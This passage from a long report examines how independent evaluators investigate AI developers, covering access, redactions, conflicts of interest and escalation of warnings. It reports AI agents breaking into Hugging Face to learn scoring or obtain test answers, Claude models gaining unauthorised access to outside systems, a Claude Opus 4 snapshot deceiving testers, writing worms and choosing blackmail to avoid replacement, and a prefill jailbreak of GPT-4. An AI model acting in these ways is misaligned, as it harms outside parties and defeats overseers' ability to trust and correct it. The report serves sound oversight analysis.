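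This makes some of METR's findings more reliable than others. OpenAI repeated the test of how many transcripts were missing, and it supplied exact times for 20 actions so that METR could check its timeline. The findings about the agents' reasons are less reliable. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas early reports held that they wanted to steal answers to the test. METR's conclusion relies partly on AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The analysis found that around 60% mainly wanted to understand the scoring and roughly 30% mainly wanted to find solutions, but the team had no time to check these classifications in detail.

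As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models, which it valued at about $400,000. This was hardly a reward, since METR could not spend it on anything else, but it made the team dependent on OpenAI for the capacity to analyse the evidence as well as for the evidence itself. OpenAI was generous with that capacity, and by the last visit it had increased tenfold the amount of text the team could process per minute.

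### What OpenAI removed and what its comments changed

METR was free to describe the broad scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It used this power mainly to protect intellectual property:

- METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.
- OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.
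- It removed details of how often the agents' working environments had reset, and of how the agents studied the resets. METR did not think readers needed these details to understand the incident.
- It removed some figures, such as details of how long the transcripts were, and parts of some agents' names.

METR states at the top of its report that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. The noted redactions may still matter, since the missing context about training might help explain why the model behaved as it did. The limit on quotations matters too, because readers trying to judge an agent's motives would want its exact words, and some of METR's paraphrases include guesses at what an unclear passage meant.

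OpenAI commented on several drafts, and METR responded by making corrections and editing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR explains in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions on the seven questions.

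OpenAI's comments therefore certainly affected the wording, though METR doesn't list the edits. There is no direct evidence that the comments changed a conclusion. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, and they became more so as the company supplied more data, since the faked records appeared only in the last round. If OpenAI was trying to suppress bad news through its comments, it had little success.

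Changes in emphasis are harder to classify. Moving a finding from the summary to a later chapter changes no conclusion, but many readers will never see the finding there. METR's praise for OpenAI raises a similar problem, since it called the company very forthcoming and the investigation an excellent precedent. The praise may be fair, because OpenAI gave the team more time and data than it had first agreed to. But METR also had a reason to make the experience look attractive to other developers. Readers could judge both issues better if METR had published its first draft with the same redactions, as it did in effect when it released two versions of its reviews of Anthropic's reports.

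OpenAI influenced the conclusions more through the scope of the investigation than through its comments. For example, METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so it could not reach an unwelcome conclusion about them. METR says it stands by its findings, but they cover only the questions OpenAI let it ask. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

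### What METR had proposed

METR's proposal of 28 July was much more ambitious than the investigation that began a day later. According to The Decoder, METR wanted developers to log incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would ask what happened and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address it.

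To investigate an incident, investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also search the training data for similar incidents and interview staff. A more thorough investigation would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepted that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Its six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of the narrower kind, and its scope did not guarantee that a fuller one would follow.

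Anthropic agreed to something closer to the proposal in September. It had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, which the two could extend. METR would have wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

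| | METR's July proposal | Investigation at OpenAI | Inquiry at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on the premises | Eight weeks, extendable |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments, and searches of training data | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the incident period |
| Staff | Interviews | Discussions with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
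| Causes in training | Included | Excluded | Not specified in the announcement |
| Publication | No terms in The Decoder's account | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Not specified in the announcement |

The inquiry led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident before METR had examined anything. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling records for METR in August, its staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no others as severe.

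Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to attack real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. To its credit, Anthropic made this correction itself, but the change suggests that a developer's first account of an incident may be wrong even when the developer is trying to be open.

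METR will still have to work out whether Anthropic has given it everything relevant. At OpenAI it could compare the transcripts with a separate store of messages and see which authors were missing. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone, so METR will need a different check.

It is unclear whether METR has published its findings. Eight weeks from September would have ended in November, but the two sides may have extended the inquiry, and the announcement gave no date for a report.

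### The dismissals at OpenAI

Anthropic's permission for employees to share confidential information looked more significant a few weeks later, when OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and reports an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

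The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in their own posts. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

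The letter also denied that the three were the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith. It did not describe the breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

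The two accounts overlap more than they appear to in the public argument. If Korbak's report of what he was told is accurate, his conversations with METR may be all or part of what OpenAI means by mishandling sensitive information. The disagreement would then be about whether those conversations broke a clear rule, and whether OpenAI would have enforced that rule against someone less critical. Neither side has published enough to settle this. Outsiders do not know what information was shared, who received it, which policies applied, what the additional breach was, or whether OpenAI had the same complaint against all three.

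### What employees risk by talking to an evaluator

Employees who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs can't tell which conversations are safe. Because they risk their careers only by telling an evaluator too much, it is sensible for them to answer only the question asked, bring a lawyer or refer the evaluator to an official spokesperson. Staff may become this cautious even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, because they can't see how their colleagues' conduct differed from ordinary cooperation.

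The Hugging Face investigation shows what an evaluator might miss if a company refuses it entry. Several OpenAI researchers told METR's team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One said the company had trained agents to cooperate with each other in some situations, which might help explain why they took orders from one another during the attack. Both remarks concerned matters outside the agreed scope, and METR published them. METR might never have known to ask about either if it had seen only the selected transcripts.

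There is no public evidence yet that OpenAI's staff have become less open. The researchers said in their letter that they feared this would happen, while OpenAI said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. METR's praise for the staff it met dates from August, before the dismissals. A decline in openness would be hard to measure, since an evaluator doesn't know what people have decided not to mention. The attestation rule in Apollo Research's pilot may also discourage cautious staff.

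A developer needs some rule about what staff may share with an evaluator. Without one, staff might pass on customers' data or a rival's secrets, and the company might respond by admitting fewer outsiders. Clear written guidance on what employees may discuss would protect both this information and those who want to cooperate.

Whistleblower law offers them little help, because it mainly protects reports to the authorities or to someone inside the company. In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. They can report it to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague with the authority to deal with it.

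SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a developer's activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety as a result of a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if those activities break no other law. But it covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the power to act, not to a private nonprofit such as METR. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has a similar limit. It gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law.

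Suppose an engineer knows that her company switched off its monitoring of a dangerous model. She would have a good claim to legal protection if she reported this to the attorney general, but she would depend on the company's permission if she told an evaluator. Most of what evaluators want to hear is also less serious, such as a doubt about a test or a hint about where to look. Whoever heard them, such remarks would rarely meet the law's standard of danger or illegality.

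For now, an employee's best protection is an agreement like Anthropic's, which gives permission in advance. Its value depends partly on whether it covers informal conversations and whether an employee could enforce it if the company later objected. The researchers' public letter on minimum conditions also asks for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters.

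## Do money, business ties and friendships bias evaluators?

An evaluator that publishes unfavorable findings about a developer could lose a fee, a customer for its other services or the goodwill of friends. Economists have measured how badly such pressures can distort inspections in another industry. In AI, the evidence so far consists of individual cases, none of which proves that an evaluator changed a finding to please a developer.

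### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Donations cover most of its costs. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, UK AISI, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction.

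METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC (2026). Its contributions for the whole of 2024 came to $13.6 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR clearly has far more money than it expected. In METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. People are now harder to find than money. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said it had been struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

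OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that no payment ever depends on the results, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report. But this promise doesn't cover whom OpenAI hires for the next assessment, and an evaluator that depends on fees wants to be hired again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

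Some evaluators think they should be paid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair compensation as part of building a field modelled on larger, well-established industries. Fees would let evaluators expand without waiting for donations.

Donors can also bias an evaluator. A foundation that funds safety testing because it fears a catastrophe may lose interest in an evaluator that keeps finding little to worry about, which would favour alarming results. This pressure could be strong, because some organisations depend heavily on one funder. Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds tests for models. Its *Funders* records a single grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

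### Accenture, Goodfire and Epoch AI

Accenture's position is the clearest conflict of interest among the current arrangements. Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, directly for its evaluation work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation work did not address the conflict.

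The joint business is probably a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, so a report that Claude was unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales. CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", which would remove the fee but not Accenture's interest in selling Claude.

None of this shows that Faculty has softened a finding or would do so. Its testers may have little contact with the consultants who sell Claude, and a large firm has a reputation to protect. But to judge the testers' independence, readers would need to know how Accenture separates the two groups and whether the testers' pay depends on the wider partnership.

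Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is more speculative. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will use its own platform in its pilot at OpenAI, and this also shows a possible buyer what the product can do. If Goodfire's owners hoped for a sale, they would have a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

The reported interest doesn't establish that OpenAI made an offer, that the two sides were negotiating when they agreed to the pilot, or that Goodfire wants to sell. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. OpenAI's reported interest and Anthropic's investment give Goodfire opposing incentives, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. These incentives matter much less while Goodfire is mostly giving OpenAI technical help than they would if it told the public that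 OpenAI's models were safe.

In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

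Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the time of the o3 launch. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back for independent testing. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known about OpenAI's role.

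The episode shows that a confidentiality clause can hide the funding as well as the findings. Readers in December 2024 lacked a fact they needed to decide how far to trust the result. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that o3's score was false. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that was a different version of the model, tested on an updated set of problems with a different set-up.

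Epoch now publishes the donations it receives of $70,000 or more. A list of donors is useful, but it might not have revealed the FrontierMath arrangement, because a developer that commissions a test is a customer, not a donor.

### METR's alleged ties to Anthropic

METR refuses fees and discloses more about its conflicts of interest than most evaluators, but it has received the most public criticism over them. Much of this criticism appeared in mid-September 2026, just after Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies.

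Some of the criticism concerns friendships that METR had already disclosed. NPR reported that METR had stated in one report that some staff and collaborators directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praised METR's candour but thought it had understated the problem. He argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the legal independence standard for auditors. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

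The social circle behind these organisations is small. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project.

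These connections make it more likely that METR's staff share assumptions with people at Anthropic, or know them socially. They don't show that any particular member of METR's embedded team has a close friend there, and an old friendship between two founders is weak evidence that a researcher who joined METR last year does. But friendship could seriously bias work like METR's November study of Anthropic, which depended heavily on judgement that outsiders couldn't check.

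Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made a different accusation about money. Protos summarises his argument in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but says it did not evaluate whether it was true. Bass's argument starts with a stake in Anthropic that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, and his wife Cari Tuna moved into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth more than $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Bass claims that this wealth helps to fund Good Ventures (the couple's foundation) and Coefficient Giving, and that these support METR, which then reviews Anthropic favourably.

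Several steps in this argument are weak. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought the couple no personal benefit. METR names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures in its public list of supporters, but it includes pooled funds and thanks "many others", so the list doesn't rule out money from either. The claim of favourable reviews is only half right, because METR has repeatedly accepted that the risk from Anthropic's models was low while judging the company's evidence inadequate.

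Bass's theory is also hard to test. He accuses Anthropic of profiting from both alarming stories about AI and reassuring safety reviews. On that view, a mild report makes the company look safe and a frightening one makes its technology look powerful, so it is hard to imagine a finding that would count against the theory.

A better documented link appears in METR's own list, which includes donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The rule METR prints beside its list excludes money from developers' employees but doesn't cover investors. This doesn't prove influence either. Tallinn has long campaigned on the dangers of AI, and he may care more about an honest warning than about the value of his shares. But METR could easily tell readers what share of its income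 comes from people or foundations that own part of a developer.

METR addresses such concerns in its published conflict of interest policy. There, according to Protos, METR says it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". METR also says it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. These statements directly address fees and personal ties, but not how METR treats a donor whose wealth depends partly on a company it assesses.

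Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. This is a fair reason to employ people with connections, but a weaker reason to assign them to the project where those connections matter.

The prospect of a future job can influence people, just as an old friendship can. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) compared the stream of outside experts joining AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. An evaluator's employee who hopes for a similar offer may hesitate to offend a potential colleague, and disclosure forms are unlikely to record that hope.

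### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that payment can corrupt an outside check comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

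The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

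The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers arranged repeat measurements there too, to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly when the factory did not choose or pay them. The factories reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

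The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. An evaluator that refuses a fee has adopted only part of the package. It might get most of the benefit, or very little if random assignment or the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement in Gujarat.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic closely resembles the old system, because the company being evaluated chose the evaluator and pays it. OpenAI's paid assessors are in a similar position. The companies METR evaluates also choose it, but they do not pay it. Experts told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers is a concern in itself.

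Cheating is also harder to define and detect in AI evaluation than in pollution auditing. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. No comparable limit exists for the risk that a model deceives its developer, and two honest evaluators can disagree about the same transcript. An evaluator under pressure could usually produce a more favorable result without inventing a number, by asking an easier question, stopping its search a little early or describing a worrying result in calmer language.

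When an auditor in Gujarat reported truthfully on a factory, the factory had reason to clean up because the regulator could punish it or even order it to close. A truthful report about an AI model may have no consequences, so the fall in pollution that was also found in Gujarat may not carry over to AI.

A factory could replace a strict auditor with another that the regulator would accept just as readily, but Anthropic would struggle to find a substitute for METR with the same reputation. This gives METR some protection against being replaced for being strict. Ordinary auditors and small or new AI evaluators lack that protection.

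AI evaluators could still adopt the repeat measurements, at least for capability tests. A developer could preserve the exact version of the model that the first evaluator tested, and a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, could rerun a random sample of the tests. This would cost little compared with a full evaluation. For now, outsiders can't even roughly compare METR's work with and without a developer's help, because METR's list doesn't include both kinds for any one developer.

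### Which remedy removes which bias

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | An individual's friendships, shares or job hopes | The organisation's need for fees, donations or access |
| Disclosure | None directly, though readers can allow for the conflict | All of them |
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing one developer's fees | Other business with the developer, friendships, and the developer's choice of evaluator |
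| Random assignment | The temptation to be lenient in order to be chosen | Friendships, other business, and the developer's control of what the evaluator sees |
| Several evaluators | One team's mistakes or loyalties | Biases that all the teams share |

Recusal works best when only one person has a conflict and someone else can do the job. In a field this small, removing everyone who has a friend at Anthropic might leave a team that doesn't understand the evidence. According to NPR, METR's policy is therefore to weigh the skills a project needs against the potential for bias. A narrower and more practical rule would let someone with a close friend at a developer run technical tests on its models, but have a colleague without such a tie write the conclusions and negotiate the redactions.

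Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort, and Epoch's experience shows the harm of not doing it, but disclosure can also backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. They exaggerated more when this incentive was disclosed, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from evaluating AI, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict in a footnote solves it.

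Pooled funding would have the most effect on evaluators that depend on fees from developers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent board could decide which evaluators get the money. No single developer could then punish a harsh report by withholding a fee. The contributors might all still prefer evaluators who are lenient toward the industry, so the board would need members the contributors didn't choose. Government money would avoid that problem but could bring political pressure, particularly in a country where the government regards its AI companies as national assets.

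Random assignment requires several evaluators that can do the same job. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same pollutants, but SecureBio's biologists can't replace Apollo's specialists in AI scheming. Random assignment could start with general tasks that more firms are qualified to do, such as checking a developer's software tests. Developers would also have to agree to admit whichever evaluator was randomly selected, and their security teams would have good reason to object to an evaluator they don't know.

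Using several evaluators is the easiest remedy to start now, and OpenAI already has four. But its pilots cover different subjects, so no evaluator checks another's answer. Even on the same question, agreement between two evaluators would be weaker evidence if both relied on the same donors, shared an office or hoped to return the following year. A nonprofit, a commercial firm and a government institute are less likely to share a bias.

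### Why refusing payment isn't enough

None of these remedies gives an evaluator access to a company that doesn't want to grant it. According to NPR, METR acknowledged in one disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR could probably do without much of the free computing power. It valued the computing it used in its Hugging Face investigation at less than 1% of the commitments it raised in 2026. But donations can't replace access to developers' unreleased models and internal records, because developers don't sell that access at a published price. Donors may even add to the pressure on METR to keep its access, if they give partly because METR can see what others can't.

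METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, Tom's Guide reported. METR approved the final text. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He also linked this to the short time evaluators get. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release.

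An evaluator with no financial or social ties to developers could still be biased by its need for access. Suppose a foundation gave an evaluator enough money to last 20 years, and nobody on its staff had ever met a developer's employee. Its first report is harsh and accurate, but the developer can hire someone else for the next model without penalty. Knowing this, the evaluator's director might cut a hostile sentence from the draft or accept a doubtful redaction. She would be trying to protect the public's only view of the next model, so she would feel she was acting responsibly and wouldn't notice the bias.

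Working with several developers reduces this pressure, since a refusal by one doesn't end the evaluator's work. It also helps if the developer has publicly announced the arrangement with no fixed end date, because journalists will ask why if it stops. A four-month pilot such as Apollo's offers less protection, because OpenAI could let it expire on schedule if it disliked the result.

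## What can an evaluator do when a private warning is ignored?

An evaluator is most aware that it depends on a developer for access when the developer has not acted on its private warning. Pressing harder may end the relationship, but staying quiet may leave the public exposed to a danger that only the two organisations know about.

A developer's apparent inaction can have an innocent explanation. The engineer who received the warning may not have passed it on, senior staff may have read it and disagreed, or the developer may have fixed the problem without telling anyone. The evaluator can rarely tell which from outside, so it makes sense to first ask someone with the power to act for a written answer.

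### Five ways to escalate

If the answer is unsatisfactory or never comes, the evaluator has five main options, which the table lists from mildest to most severe.

| Option | What the evaluator needs | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the warning to senior staff or the board | A contact above the testing team, and an account that a non-specialist can follow | Losing time, and the goodwill of the team it went over |
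| Record its disagreement in a report | The right to publish, or at least to say that a concern is unresolved | Redaction of the evidence, so that readers see only a difference of opinion |
| Withdraw | Other work or money, and the right to announce its departure | Losing sight of the problem, and a more lenient replacement |
| Tell a government body | An agency able to understand the finding and act on it, and a contract or law that allows the disclosure | A legal dispute, a leak, or no response |
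| Publish the finding | Solid evidence, and permission to use anything confidential in it | A lawsuit, loss of access to this developer and perhaps others, and helping attackers |

An evaluator doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can record its disagreement and keep working with the developer, but if it withdraws, it can no longer observe the problem. Withdrawing also puts little pressure on the developer if the evaluator can't announce it, because the public won't find out, just as it doesn't when a company silently leaves an assessment.

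It can also be hard to find the right government body. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. One belongs to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and another to CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates repairs to software flaws. Both take reports about any company's systems. But CISA's form is for security incidents and CERT's is for vulnerabilities, so a finding that an unreleased model deceives its testers fits neither very well.

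### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for sabotage and deception. In most of the tests, the model was instructed to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic's system card reproduces Apollo's summary of the results.

Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs, the snapshot tried to write self-spreading worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe through deception, and found it less able than two earlier Claude models to sabotage other AI systems. It still advised Anthropic against deploying the snapshot, internally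 or externally.

Anthropic says it had already observed much the same behaviour. It blamed most of this on a wider fault in early versions of the model, which obeyed harmful instructions from whoever set them up. While investigating, its staff found they had accidentally left out the only training dataset that dealt with such instructions. Anthropic restored the dataset, and because it did not think the omission was the only cause, it also made several other changes.

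As far as Anthropic's results show, no one ran Apollo's tests on the final model. Anthropic instead tried similar scenarios with its own automated audit tool, and concluded that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. Its other tests were partly reassuring, as the final model very rarely carried out the kinds of harmful instruction that early snapshots had followed. But in a contrived scenario where its only options were to accept being replaced or to blackmail an engineer, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when its replacement shared its values.

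A commenter in the forum discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* called it "a strange choice" to commission Apollo, receive such advice and not bring Apollo back. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* gives a better reason for a second test. An obvious fault can hide subtler ones, because testers may blame everything they see on it. Apollo might have seen what else was wrong once Anthropic had fixed the obedience problem. The same post accepts that the released model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

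Apollo had advised Anthropic against deploying one snapshot or using it internally. Anthropic released a later version that it had tried to repair, so it did not entirely ignore the warning. In its account of the tests, Anthropic does not say whether it stopped using the snapshot internally. Outsiders also cannot tell how much Apollo's advice contributed to the repairs, because Anthropic had found similar behaviour itself.

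A warning about a model applies to the version the evaluator tested. A developer can respond by changing the model and then judge for itself whether the change was enough. An evaluator could guard against this by agreeing with the developer at the start that it may repeat any test that leads it to advise against release. The second round would take less work because the tests would already exist, though it could delay a launch by several days.

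The public learned of Apollo's advice because Anthropic chose to publish it. Fortune noted at the time that Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for publishing safety reports on their latest models late or not at all. If a developer published nothing, an evaluator with the same finding might have had no permitted way to make it public.

### Nathan Labenz and the OpenAI board

An earlier case shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on how to escalate a concern. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, got early access to GPT-4 in August 2022 as an OpenAI customer, and then joined about 30 outside testers on its red team. He told the story in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, in the essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and on his own podcast. He also discussed it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. His account is the only source for OpenAI's side of these private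 exchanges.

Labenz spent two months testing the model, for up to 80 hours a week by his estimate. The first version would help with almost any request, however harmful. OpenAI later gave him a "safety" version that was supposed to refuse harmful ones. It refused when he asked directly how to kill as many people as possible, but it answered if he wrote the first few words of its reply. He reported this, and OpenAI's staff said they couldn't reproduce it.

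He told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's release, because he thought the model was too weak to do catastrophic harm. But he worried that OpenAI's ability to control its models was falling behind their power, and that the next one might be too dangerous to release. When he asked what conditions OpenAI had set for a release, the staff running the project said they couldn't discuss them. He replied that he would have to tell someone more senior.

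Labenz first consulted a few friends in AI safety research, who advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it, and she promised to look into his concerns. Meanwhile, another tester told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and OpenAI removed Labenz from the project for talking to people outside the company. The board member then wrote that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally.

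He considered going to the press or a member of Congress but decided to wait, and later admitted that he had also worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. Within weeks the company launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and safeguards that worked much better than those he had tested. He concluded that OpenAI was more serious about safety than he had feared. He also told the company that keeping testers uninformed might drive some of them to drastic action. By his account, OpenAI's team agreed that it had learned from the experience and would do some things differently.

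OpenAI cited Labenz's outside conversations, not his approach to the board, as its reason for removing him. He had discussed a secret model with friends who had no right to know about it, and a company could reasonably object to that even if it welcomed his criticism. But he needed those friends to find a board member for him. If OpenAI had given its testers a contact on the board from the beginning, he could have raised the concern without revealing anything to outsiders.

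The board member also seems to have relied on the people Labenz was complaining about to judge whether he was trustworthy. A board that receives a warning like this needs someone outside the team to check it, and here a director could have started by trying the model herself.

Later events don't fully settle whether Labenz was right. OpenAI's safeguards improved, as its staff had said they would. But a prompt he had written in 2022 to make GPT-4 trick people into revealing information worked on every version of the model for about a year. If he had gone to the press in October 2022, he would have been right about the weak controls but might have misjudged OpenAI's plans.

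### Deadlines in software security

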